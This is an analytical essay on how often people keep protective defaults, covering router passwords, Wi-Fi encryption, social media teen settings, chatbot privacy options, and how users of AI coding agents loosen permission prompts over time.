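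*All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reports results from a security checker made by the antivirus company Avast, which users ran from inside 15.5 million homes in December 2018. Fewer than 17% of TP-Link home routers in North America had a guessable password, compared with nearly half in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Only about 3% of homes in the data were visible from the internet, so a scan like Cui and Stolfo's would have missed nearly all of them.

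"Guessable" covers both shared factory passwords and common passwords that users chose, so these figures don't show how many factory passwords were left in place either. Kumar and colleagues also warn that the software tells users about weak passwords, so some had probably fixed the problem before the scan recorded in the data. The regional gap is striking because all these routers came from the same manufacturer. Users' habits could explain it, but so could differences in router models or in the practices of the providers and technicians who installed them.

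A low rate in these checks is consistent with a high rate in the surveys. Suppose one router in five ships with a shared default password, the rest ship with unique ones, and 81% of owners keep whatever they get. About 16% of all routers would then accept a shared factory password, close to the figure for North America, while 81% would still have a factory password. Device checks are better for estimating how many routers are exposed, but they miss owners who kept a unique factory password, so surveys are better for estimating how many owners have done nothing.

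### Following the same devices for four months

Cui and Stolfo also measured whether factory passwords stayed in place over time. At the end of December 2009 they had a list of 102,896 devices that accepted their factory passwords. On 20 April 2010 they could reach 54,429 of them, and 52,661 of those (96.75%) still accepted the same password.

That percentage leaves out the 48,467 devices they could no longer reach. Some were probably switched off or had a new internet address. Owners may have replaced others, or closed the login page to outsiders, which removes much of the danger even if the factory password stays. If every missing device had left the factory password, persistence for the whole group would be at its lowest possible value:

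*52,661 ÷ 102,896 = 51%*

If every missing device still had it, persistence would be at its highest:

*(52,661 + 48,467) ÷ 102,896 = 98%*

The 96.75% figure is right for the whole group only if the missing devices were like the others. That is doubtful, because a more careful owner would be more likely to close the login page or replace the device. If half of the missing devices still had the factory password, the figure for the whole group would be 75%.

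If we take the 96.75% at face value and assume a constant rate, three periods of four months give persistence after a year:

*0.9675 × 0.9675 × 0.9675 = 0.91*

Ye and colleagues' estimate is also 91%, but this is a coincidence. The change rate is about 0.8% a month, much slower than the 3% a month at which Madrian and Shea's savers abandoned their default package. At 0.8% a month, half of the devices would still have their factory passwords after seven years, though owners would have replaced many of the devices by then. With the lower bound of 51%, only 13% would still have their factory passwords after a year. The follow-up therefore supports a claim about the devices that stayed reachable, but provides very little evidence about the rest.

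Even for those devices, the 91% figure shouldn't be applied to new ones. Every device on the list had already kept its factory password for some time, possibly for years, so the list left out owners who changed the password on the first day. If 400 of every 1,000 buyers changed the password during setup, and 0.8% of the remaining owners changed it each month, a researcher who started counting after setup would see only 600 devices. A year later, about 545 would still have the factory password, which is 91% of the 600 but just over half of the original 1,000.

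Over time, the owners most likely to change their factory settings do so and leave the group, and those who remain are increasingly the ones who never will, so the rate of change may slow. It could also jump, since a single provider might change the password on many thousands of devices at once. A study of AI safeguards that began with established users would likewise miss anyone who had switched a safeguard off in the first week.

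### Encryption that came switched on

Wi-Fi encryption is easier to study than passwords, because a network broadcasts which kind it uses. For *Not All ISPs Equally Secure Home Users*, Schreuders and Bhat drove around residential areas of Leeds in late 2012 and recorded the names and encryption of 7,847 networks. They could match 5,158 of them to a provider by their factory names. The other 2,689 included hidden networks and routers that people had configured themselves.

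| Encryption | Networks with a provider's factory name | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| WEP (broken since 2001) | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| WPA (outdated) | 8.2% | 26.7% |
| WPA2 (the best then in common use) | 86.3% | 58.5% |

Only 12 of the 5,158 networks with a provider's name had no encryption, compared with 120 of the 2,689 other networks. Schreuders and Bhat suggest that some owners of unencrypted networks had deliberately opened them to other people. At first sight, it seems that almost nobody switches off a protective default that causes them no trouble.

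But the method of finding the providers' routers favours that result, because a router appears in the first column only if its owner kept the factory name, and people who keep one default tend to keep others. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 87% of Chinese respondents who had kept the default Wi-Fi password had also kept the default administrator password, as had all such respondents in the English survey. A customer who renamed the network and switched off its encryption would appear under "other networks" in Leeds.

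We can put an upper bound on this effect. Suppose all 120 unencrypted networks in the second column were renamed routers from providers, and none of the encrypted ones were. Then 132 of 5,278 provider routers, or 2.5%, would have had no encryption. More than 97% would still have kept encryption on, provided that these routers had shipped with it on.

Older surveys hint that router defaults mattered, though the fact that many people keep a setting doesn't prove that the default had a large effect. In *A systematic methodology for continuous WLAN abundance and security analysis*, Lindroos, Hakkala and Virtanen (2021) describe a series of surveys from Auckland in which the share of networks with encryption rose from 40% in 2003 to 100% in 2015. They attribute the low early rates to people's unfamiliarity with Wi-Fi. Routers' defaults also improved over those years, and surveys of this kind can't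 separate the effect of better defaults from that of growing familiarity.

Schreuders and Bhat's Leeds study allows a better comparison, within one company. All the networks they identified as BT's Home Hub 1.0 and 1.5 still used WEP, although cryptographers had shown more than a decade earlier that it was broken. BT's newer hubs used WPA2. Customers' preferences probably don't explain this difference, and they seem to have kept what BT gave them. The study would have detected any owner who had switched an old hub to better encryption but kept the network's name, and it found none. This is strong evidence of inertia if the old hubs offered a better option, which the study doesn't establish.

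If Leeds was typical, more than 800,000 BT customers were using WEP. Schreuders and Bhat blame the providers' upgrade policies, because the hubs BT was giving to new customers were comparatively well configured. WEP had once been the standard way to protect a home network, but as its flaws became known, owners who left the setting unchanged became less safe every year.

Network names also provide a rough check on survey answers. Two thirds of the Leeds networks had a provider's factory name, and the true share on factory names must have been higher, because the rest included routers that people had bought elsewhere. This is reasonably consistent with Broadband Genie's surveys between 2022 and 2025, in which 85% to 89% of respondents said they had never changed their network name. Lindroos and colleagues could identify a factory name on only about 40% of 720 networks in a Finnish city, but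 their sample was probably less residential, since 38% of the devices came from Cisco or Ruckus, which sell mainly to organisations.

A router that shows a factory network name may still have had its settings changed by its owner. One reader who commented on ISPreview's 2025 report had copied the network name and Wi-Fi password from an old BT router to each new one, which saves reconnecting every device.

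The routers in Leeds also show that "on default settings" is too broad a description to be useful, because an owner who changes nothing can keep both protective and dangerous settings. Schreuders and Bhat examined a recent Virgin Media router that came with modern encryption and its own Wi-Fi password, but its default administrator password was "changeme".

### Passwords that people chose for themselves

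A new Wi-Fi password may not be better than the factory one it replaces, although advice to change factory passwords assumes it will be. *False Sense of Security on Protected Wi-Fi Networks*, a study from Singapore, tested how predictable the passwords on 3,352 networks were and found 536 weak ones, or 16%.

| Type of weak password | Share of the 536 |
|---|---|
| Phone number | 44.7% |
| Simple combination of letters or digits | 26.9% |
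| Dictionary-based | 15.2% |
| Possible factory default | 7.1% |
| Significant date | 4.1% |
| National identity number | 2.0% |

About 93% of the weak passwords therefore seem to have been chosen by users. That alone doesn't show that users choose worse passwords than manufacturers do, because the researchers didn't know how many of the 3,352 networks had user-chosen passwords. If users had chosen 93% of all the passwords, theirs and the factory ones would have been weak equally often. If they had chosen a smaller share, factory passwords were weak less often, and Broadband Genie's surveys suggest that in Britain the share is about a third.

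The test focused on the kinds of password people tend to choose, so it was more likely to guess those than a random factory password. This only partly weakens the result, because a password that is harder to predict is better, whoever chose it. Some manufacturers also set weak passwords. Several TP-Link models came with one that was only eight digits long.

People have a sensible reason to choose something like a phone number, since they will remember it. Cui and Stolfo's team lost several months of scan results when the only member who knew the passphrase to their encrypted drive forgot it and the drive erased itself. A factory password printed on the router's label is harder to lose.

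A strength meter, which rates a new password as the owner types it, does not solve the problem either. When Ye and colleagues showed people a setup screen with one, 30% to 40% of Chinese respondents in each age group said they would pick a simple password that the meter would still rate "very strong".

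## How often do people change the safety settings of consumer apps and chatbots?

Social media accounts have safety settings that limit who can contact the user and what appears in the feed. These settings are more like AI safeguards than router passwords are, because they can keep people from something they want. Many users are children, whose parents may influence the settings.

### Trials on imitation social networks

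Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has commissioned several randomised trials in which people use an imitation social network. *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (Ofcom, 2026) describes the latest, with 3,201 adults and 5,717 children aged 13 to 17. Participants scrolled through a feed, and after the sixth post a pop-up invited them to review their safety settings. Those who accepted saw nine settings, all switched on, and could switch off any of them. The settings included hiding the user's location, keeping the user out of friend suggestions and blocking messages from strangers.

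About three quarters of participants opened the settings page, and 92% of them left every protection on. The protections also stayed on for people who never opened the page, so 94% of all participants finished with every protection on. The rates were almost identical for teenagers and adults, although Ofcom had thought the two groups might respond differently.

The trial also tested three ways of discouraging changes. One group saw a line under each category of settings explaining the risk of turning them off. A second group saw the same warning in a pop-up when they tried to save a change, and a third had to confirm all their changes before leaving the page. A control group saw no warning. None of the three warnings made a detectable difference, but only about 6% of participants changed anything, so there were few people to dissuade.

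Everyone in the trial started with the settings on, so it measured whether people kept them, not how much the default influenced that choice. Verian's *Adults and Under 18s Trial* (2026), the technical report from the company that ran it, gives some evidence of inertia. Of the adults who left the message settings on, 45% said they wanted strangers to be able to message them on real social media, so they seem to have kept a setting they didn't want. But the imitation network had no messaging, so the setting had no effect on them. The few people who changed a setting didn't always want the result either. Among adults who switched off a location setting, 26% wanted strangers to see their location, compared with 29% of those who left these settings on. Some of the adults who switched one off were probably just trying out the controls.

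### When the default hides part of the feed

Fewer people kept a protective default that hid some posts from their feed. In the main trial of Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024), 3,500 adults signed up for a mock social network and chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". The reduced feed was chosen by 24% when neither option was pre-selected and by 15% when all content was pre-selected. Ofcom later gave another 700 adults the same choice with the reduced feed pre-selected, and 42% kept it.

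So 85% of people kept the permissive default and 42% kept the protective one, which gives a default effect of 27 percentage points:

*42% − 15% = 27 percentage points*

That gap happens to equal the average in Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis. Most people rejected the protective default, but nearly three times as many ended up with the reduced feed as when the default was all content. A safeguard can therefore have a large default effect even if most users switch it off. The estimate is rough because Ofcom recruited the 700 participants separately and didn't randomly assign people to the two defaults.

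Ofcom's *Testing user controls with children* (2025) reports a similar trial with 2,403 children aged 13 to 17, who chose whether the network should recommend harmful content to them.

| Who had the protective default | What it limited | Chose this option with no default | Kept it as the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 adults signing up | Sensitive posts | 24% | 42% |
| 614 children signing up | Recommendations of harmful content | 51% to 54% | 69% |
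| 3,201 adults already browsing | Contact, visibility and location | Not tested | 94% |
| 5,717 children already browsing | Contact, visibility and location | Not tested | 94% |

Pre-selecting the protective option added 18 points among adults and at least 15 among children. Because these effects are similar, children probably kept the option more often mainly because more of them wanted it regardless of the default. The wording may have contributed to this difference, since children read about "harmful" content and adults about "sensitive" content.

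At least two differences could explain why so many more people kept the contact settings. Blocking strangers took nothing away on a network without messaging, whereas the reduced feed removed posts that people might have wanted to see. The sign-up screen also showed everyone both options, while people who were already browsing had to open a page, untick a setting and save the change. The trials can't show how much each difference contributed.

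One attempt to reinforce the children's default seems to have backfired. Another 604 children saw the same pre-selected option with a message explaining that the content would still be on the platform but would not appear directly in their feed. Of these children, 63% kept the default, six percentage points fewer than without the message, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It came almost entirely from boys, 68% of whom kept the default without the message and 55% with it. Among children who overrode the default without seeing the message, 57% wanted to see what the platform had and 35% didn't want to miss what their friends were seeing. One child in the trial wrote that the setting was "for babies". The message may have reminded some boys that there was something to look for.

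### What happens after the first choice

In the adult sign-up trial, participants browsed 24 posts and then said whether their choice of content still suited them. People who had chosen all content saw 12 sensitive posts, and those who had chosen the reduced feed saw two. Keeping or changing the choice took one click, and 88% kept it. People who had started with all content pre-selected were no more likely to switch than anyone else, although Ofcom had expected them to be.

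*How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the trial, reports that about 12% of those who had chosen all content moved to the reduced feed, most often because something had upset them. About 13% moved the other way, mainly out of curiosity. If rates like these continued, a safeguard would gain users as well as lose them, so a persistence figure that counted only departures would understate how many people the safeguard covered.

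People seldom look at these settings unless something prompts them. In a second trial, Ofcom started all participants on the full feed and recorded who opened the content settings. Only 4% of those who saw no prompt opened them, compared with 17% to 23% of those who saw one. Between 7% and 13% of those who saw a prompt ended up with the reduced feed. In the 2026 trial, three quarters of participants opened the settings, perhaps because they couldn't dismiss the pop-up for the first five seconds. On a real platform, most people would keep their settings without ever seeing them, as most router owners do. In an Ofcom survey, 26% of respondents said they had used content controls at some point.

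### Instagram's default restrictions

In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram, which have protections on by default. Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024) lists protections such as a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes each day and a sleep mode that mutes notifications between 10 pm and 7 am. Meta says that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 have kept the default restrictions. In October 2025 it added a content setting modelled on films rated 13+, and nine in ten teenagers have kept it, according to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026).

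These figures measure something different from Ofcom's 94%, despite looking similar, because the teenagers couldn't loosen all the settings on their own. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen any of the default restrictions, and under-18s need it to loosen the content setting. Testers hired by Meta confirmed that teenagers couldn't select the looser content option alone. The 97% therefore includes teenagers who were happy with the restrictions, those who never asked a parent and those whose parents said no.

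The change made by the remaining one in ten teenagers, who switched away from the default content setting, is just as hard to interpret. Parents can also choose a stricter option called Limited Content, so some of these teenagers may have ended up with more protection.

### Why optional protections reach so few people

Meta had offered similar protections earlier as optional features. Take a Break, launched in 2021, let users set reminders to stop scrolling, and Quiet Mode, launched in 2023, silenced notifications at night. In 2026, 29 American states took Meta to trial, accusing it of deliberately designing its apps to hook children. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that adoption was 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, based on internal documents shown to jurors. The 1.8% was the share of teenagers who used the feature at one point, according to Michigan Public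 (2026).

Meta had published a much higher number. In December 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Both figures can be right, because they have different denominators:

*coverage of an optional protection = share who switch it on × share of those who keep it on*

*coverage of a protection that ships on = share of all users who keep it on*

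Suppose 2% of teenagers switch on a reminder and 90% of them keep it, so that it covers 1.8% of all teenagers. If the same reminder were on by default and half of all teenagers switched it off, it would cover 50%, about 28 times as many. We can't assume that 90% would keep the default, because the teenagers who switched the reminder on themselves had wanted it. But about 98% of teenagers would have to switch the default off before it covered as few of them as the optional version.

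People have to know that an optional tool exists, find it and decide that they want it before they use it, and some drop out at each step. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's safety features, testified that Quiet Mode was hard to find in the app. An optional tool also does nothing until someone uses it. Ofcom tested this with 2,800 adults on an imitation video site. About as many people eventually skipped harmful videos that played automatically as when the site skipped them by default, but many more saw some of the harmful material first.

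Parental controls require an adult to take the same steps. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) reviewed company documents released in American lawsuits against Meta and TikTok. They found that optional safety tools, including parental controls, often reached fewer than 2% of users who were minors. At the trial, Mosseri could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts with parental controls turned on.

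Inaction by parents helps to explain both the 97% and the figures below 2%. When a 14-year-old's parents do nothing, optional controls stay off, but the default restrictions stay on because the child needs permission to loosen them. Two companies' 2026 promises to Ofcom differ in the same way. The Star's *TikTok, YouTube lag on UK child safety as rivals act, regulator says* (2026) reports that Snap will block adult strangers from contacting children by default, while Roblox will let parents disable direct messages for under-16s, which will protect only children whose parents use the option.

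Companies know how much the default matters. According to Chapman and Steinberg, Meta correctly predicted internally that 99% of teenagers would not use optional break reminders. Volichenko testified that his team had argued for switching Take a Break on automatically for younger teenagers (Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, Meta considered this and refused because it expected the change to affect its core metrics. TikTok's leadership at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%.

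Meta's fear of losing audience makes sense only if it expected many teenagers to keep the reminder and act on it. The banks in Willis's overdraft example had to persuade customers to give up a protective default, but Meta chose its own default and could leave the protection off.

Meta has included such features in Teen Accounts since 2024, but having them switched on only partly protects teenagers. Mosseri told the court that the break notifications "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". A teenager who left a reminder on for years but dismissed it every evening would still count as having kept the default.

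The terms of Meta's August 2026 settlement include content limits and private accounts by default, as well as stronger parental controls (Psychiatric Times, 2026). The first change under the settlement came in December, when Instagram let American teenagers opt out of its algorithm (Hutchinson, 2026). Teenagers have to choose the opt-out themselves, and the record of Take a Break suggests that few will unless the app prompts them.

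### Chatbot settings

Chatbots have similar settings, but there is less evidence about what people do with them. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. To use them, a parent and a teenager had to link their accounts, and either could invite the other. Linking switched on stricter content limits that only the parent could switch off. The teenager could end the link, but the parent then received a notice.

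In this design, two people have to act before the content limits apply, but the limits then stay on by default. If families behave as they did on Instagram, few will link their accounts, and most of those who do will keep the limits. A company could then truthfully report that very few linked families turn the limits off, even though the limits cover few teenagers. OpenAI also announced that it would estimate users' ages and apply teenage settings automatically, without relying on parents.

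Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) mentions planned controls that would let parents see how their teenagers interact with AI. Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Those users have no setting to change, so a change rate would be meaningless.

Privacy settings often default to the less protective option. In 2025, OpenAI could train its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless users opted out. Similarly, Google's Gemini saved adults' activity unless they turned that setting off. When Anthropic asked existing Claude users that year whether it could train on their chats, the switch on the form was already set to yes. People who leave these settings alone give up some privacy, so inertia leaves them less protected, as it does when they keep a router's shared default password.

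It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Character.AI has published the share of users who change any of these settings. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can say whether chatbot users are more or less likely than router owners to keep the defaults.

Outside researchers have come closest to answering this question with memory, a feature that stores facts about users and draws on them in later conversations. In spring 2025, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 400 American ChatGPT users to look at what the chatbot had stored about them (*Personalization in Practice*). It had stored something about 60% of them, and 55% of those people hadn't known the feature existed, so they can't have decided to keep it. However, the 60% doesn't measure how many users left the default unchanged, because the researchers had asked everyone to enable personalisation for the study.

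After reading their stored memories, 91% of participants said they would keep using the memory feature. By the end of the study, after seeing how ChatGPT tailored its answers to them, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. Among another 400 people who used Gemini, which drew on their search history, the share fell from 92% to 27%.

People can want to change a setting and still leave it alone, as Ofcom's participants did when they kept a block on messages they said they wanted to receive. Only 26% of the ChatGPT users and 33% of the Gemini users asked for instructions on switching personalisation off. They were probably the most likely to switch it off, but Wang and colleagues did not report how many did. The change of mind within a single session also suggests that many people had no settled preference, and people without one tend to keep a default.

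ChatGPT users' choice of model also suggests inertia. Until August 2025, users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, generally had to select one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users had been using one on a given day. After OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically, the shares rose to 24% and 7%. Some of the increase may have come from interest in a new model, and choosing a model isn't a safety decision. But the low starting figures suggest that most people used the default model even when a more capable one was in the menu.

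### Going around a safeguard

People can also avoid a safeguard without changing a setting. A 14-year-old who signs up to Instagram as an adult doesn't get a Teen Account, so its restrictions never apply. Meta acknowledges in *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) that teenagers may try to avoid the restrictions, and says it will use age prediction to find those who claim to be adults.

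When teenagers register with false ages, persistence can overstate how many of them the default restrictions cover. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 teenagers on a network have registered as adults and the other 800 have teen accounts. If 97% of the 800 keep the default restrictions, the network can report persistence of 97%, but the restrictions cover only 776 of the 1,000 teenagers, or 78%. Stricter rules could widen the gap. If the network made the restrictions impossible to loosen, persistence would rise to 100%, but more teenagers might lie about their age.

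Others use a different service. In Ofcom's children's trial, 37% of those who overrode the default without seeing the extra message said they already saw harmful content on other platforms. Chatbot users can do the same, since a parent's limits on a teenager's account don't apply to another company's chatbot, and an adult whose chatbot declines a request can ask a different one. In both cases, the first company would still count the user as having kept its defaults.

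## How often do users of AI agents loosen the permissions they start with?

The evidence on AI safeguards is better for coding agents than for chatbots, because some of the companies that make agents have published figures from their logs. A coding agent such as Claude Code takes a task from the user, then reads files, edits them and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) until it finishes or gets stuck. Some of those commands could delete a week's work or publish a company's code online. Until August 2026, Claude Code started most users in Manual mode, which required their approval before each file edit or shell command, but not before reading or searching files.

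Someone who saw a permission prompt could refuse the command, approve it once, or click "don't ask again" to stop prompts for that type of command. Users could also write allow-rules, which list commands the agent may run without asking. Some rules are narrow, such as one for a program that formats code. Others are very broad, such as one for any Python program, which is close to permission to do anything because the agent can write the program itself. Users could also start a session with all prompts bypassed, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls unsafe in most situations.

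Bypassing prompts is less risky in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish people who bypassed prompts in a sandbox from people who did so on their everyday computer, so they don't show how many were left unprotected.

### New users and heavy users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve, so the agent never stopped for permission. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the automated reviewer in March, after these figures were published, so no automated check had replaced the user's approval in these sessions.

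The 20% is striking because these users had barely started. Many of them must have given up the prompts within days or weeks.

The 40% figure applies to unusually heavy users. The study was published 152 days after 19 September, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to growing trust, and adds that some users may have been setting up the product the way they wanted. But the average could also rise without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 always use auto-approve and 800 never do. If 100 of the 200 and 150 of the 800 reach 750 sessions, auto-approve accounts for 20% of first sessions and 40% of 750th sessions. This could happen if people who dislike the prompts but keep them on tend to give up on the product, or if people without prompts complete more sessions.

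Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The autonomy they reported giving their agents varied more between developers than between kinds of work.

There is also evidence that individual users change. In a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), reported in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Some of the rise in auto-approve therefore probably comes from individuals changing their behavior, but Anthropic would have to follow the same accounts from their first session to show how much.

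Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic sees this as a different way of supervising, in which users watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

This is plausible, but when a single command can do the harm, an interruption is a poor substitute for a prompt, which comes before the command runs. By the time a user interrupts, the command may have deleted files. Most interruptions also don't seem to be about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

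Independent data show slightly fewer interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed sessions that open-source developers had chosen to log publicly, and found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Users objected to the agent's work far more often after it had stopped, in about 46% of their prompts, which is soon enough to fix bad code but too late to undo a password leak.

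### Half of users had written an allow-rule

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a fuller picture.

| What Anthropic counted | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Had written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
| Had bypassed prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Began with prompts bypassed | 25% | Interactive sessions |

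The 25% is a share of sessions, so the share of users who bypass prompts could be higher or lower. If 10 of every 100 users ran three sessions each and always bypassed prompts, while the other 90 ran one session each and never did, prompts would be bypassed in 30 of 120 sessions, or 25%. The figure would also be 25% if every user bypassed prompts in one session out of four.

The 25% figure also doesn't show that users had become more cautious since February, when heavy users ran over 40% of their sessions on full auto-approve. It covers all users' interactive sessions, not just those of heavy users, and when it was measured, auto mode gave people another way to avoid prompts.

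The two shares of users overlap, because the same person can write a rule and click "don't ask again". If both describe the same population, at least 62% had loosened something, and at most 38% had never loosened the prompts for shell commands. The 62% includes both people who clicked once to exempt a harmless command and people who bypassed everything. It therefore measures how many users left the strictest setting, but not how much protection they gave up.

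Users' allow-rules suggest that many loosened their permissions a lot. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which it considers almost equivalent. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those with an allow-rule. The share of all active command-line users with a very broad rule is about 48% in the first case and about 24% in the second.

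The share of users with an allow-rule was also growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If the user base had stayed the same, this would mean that nearly 9% of those without a rule wrote one each month. By comparison, Madrian and Shea's savers left their default pension package at about 3% a month, and the factory passwords that Cui and Stolfo tracked disappeared at about 0.8% a month. The 9% is a rough estimate because people were joining and leaving. New users without rules would lower the share, while users who disliked the prompts and left would raise it.

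### Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Other companies have published less. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and, in its Default mode, asks the user when it needs to do something outside it. A Full Access mode removes these limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, say that the limits frustrate users, some of whom switch to Full Access or write overly permissive rules. In OpenAI's internal traffic, they found that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python", the same kind of broad rule that many Claude Code users have. They don't give the exact percentage, or the share of users on Full Access.

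Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, doesn't seem to have published how many people use its Run Everything mode. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox. Gomes and McPeak studied the mode where an automated check reviews riskier actions, which is now the default for new users. They report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the agent interrupted the user at least once in about 7% of chats in that mode. Neither figure measures the share of users who changed a setting.

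Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* describes a default mode for GitHub Copilot that asks for confirmation where required, and two looser modes. Techzine reports that a later release of Microsoft's editor enabled the loosest mode, Autopilot, by default, but this may mean only that users can select it without enabling it first. GitHub and Microsoft don't appear to have published how many people use each mode. They evidently expect some companies to want prompts kept on, since GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a way for administrators to stop staff from skipping them.

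*Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 2,660 shared setups for coding agents and found that 15.4% either pre-approved a broad range of commands or didn't specify which version of an add-on package to fetch. The figure combines two problems and counts setups, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 49.5% of users. But anyone who copies a permissive setup starts with looser permissions without having chosen to loosen them.

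### Testing the router prediction

Claude Code is therefore the only one of these agents with the data to test the argument from routers. In Broadband Genie's latest survey, 81% of respondents had never changed their router's administrator password. If Claude Code users kept their defaults as often, about 19% would have changed their permissions. Instead, 49.5% had written an allow-rule, and 62% had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again".

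Users began 25% of sessions with prompts bypassed. That is much closer to 19%, but only by coincidence, because the prediction is about people and a few heavy users could account for most of those sessions. In some of the other 75%, users' allow-rules had already removed many of the prompts.

Another comparison supports the router argument better. In the same Broadband Genie survey, 53% of respondents had changed at least one router setting, which isn't far below 62%. However, a router has dozens of settings that an owner might change for many different reasons, and some owners have had theirs for years. The Claude Code figures concern one safeguard in a product that many people had used for only a few months.

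A more serious objection is that coding agents attract technically skilled people. Only 24% of the readers who answered ISPreview's 2017 survey still had the default administrator password. In Ye and colleagues' sample, where more than 40% had studied or worked in IT, 59% had changed it. Claude Code users don't look unusual compared with these groups, so the prediction may have failed only because it was based on ordinary households.

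Skill probably does explain part of the gap, since people who write software know what a settings file is. But it doesn't explain why they made themselves less safe. A skilled router owner who replaces a shared factory password gains protection, whereas a developer who bypasses permission prompts gives some up. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to prevent this either. Wu and colleagues found that developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't. (Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.)

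Comparing programmers with other users would help show whether technical skill affects how often people loosen permissions, but Anthropic hasn't published that comparison. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed sessions from about 235,000 people. Software workers were the largest group, and many others worked in business, design, management or science. If people in those jobs loosened permissions as often as programmers did, technical skill would matter less than the permission prompts.

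### Why repeated prompts wear people down

Unlike router passwords, permission prompts can interrupt users' work many times a day. In the tests described in Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), Copilot's agent, in its default mode, stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 in another. At OpenAI, according to Trębacz and colleagues, manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times in a sample of 10,000 actions, or about once every 14 actions. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and each message they send sets off about ten actions.

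Even a very patient user will eventually give in if the question comes up often enough. Suppose each prompt carries the same small chance, *p*, that the user decides to stop being asked. Then:

*share still on the default after n prompts = (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p*, the chance that a user changes the default at any one prompt, is one in a thousand, 37% of users still have the default after 1,000 prompts. At 50 prompts a day, that takes 20 working days. A router owner who thinks about the password once a year, with the same chance of changing it each time, would almost certainly still have the default password after five years. The two users could be equally reluctant to change settings but keep their defaults for very different lengths of time.

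In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time. Such users would keep the default long after others had changed it, so the share of users still on the default would fall more and more slowly, as it probably does with factory passwords.

Loosening a permission also benefits the user immediately, because the next command runs without a pause and the user can leave a long task running. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A new router password has no visible effect on the day the owner sets it, and the attack it protects against might never have happened.

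The change is also easy, because "don't ask again" appears in the prompt itself. But ease can't be the whole explanation. Half of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, which takes more thought than a click, and people bypassed prompts even though Anthropic advised against it. In the research on defaults, people often keep a default because they take it as a recommendation. Here, the prompts were apparently annoying enough that many people ignored a recommendation they had seen in writing.

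If repeated prompts are the main reason people turn approvals off, prompting less often should help people keep them on. Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. In the example above, cutting 1,000 prompts to 600 would raise the share of users still on the default from 37% to 55%, without any change in the users. This is only a calculation, and Cursor hasn't published whether its sandbox made people less likely to turn approvals off.

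### What a kept prompt catches

A permission prompt, unlike a router's encryption, protects users only if they read it and refuse when they should. A user can therefore keep the default for years and get very little protection from it.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they were careless, because most prompts concern routine commands, and a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were bad ideas. A better sign of inattention is the contrast with plans, 39% of which users rejected. This shows they were willing to disagree with the agent, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

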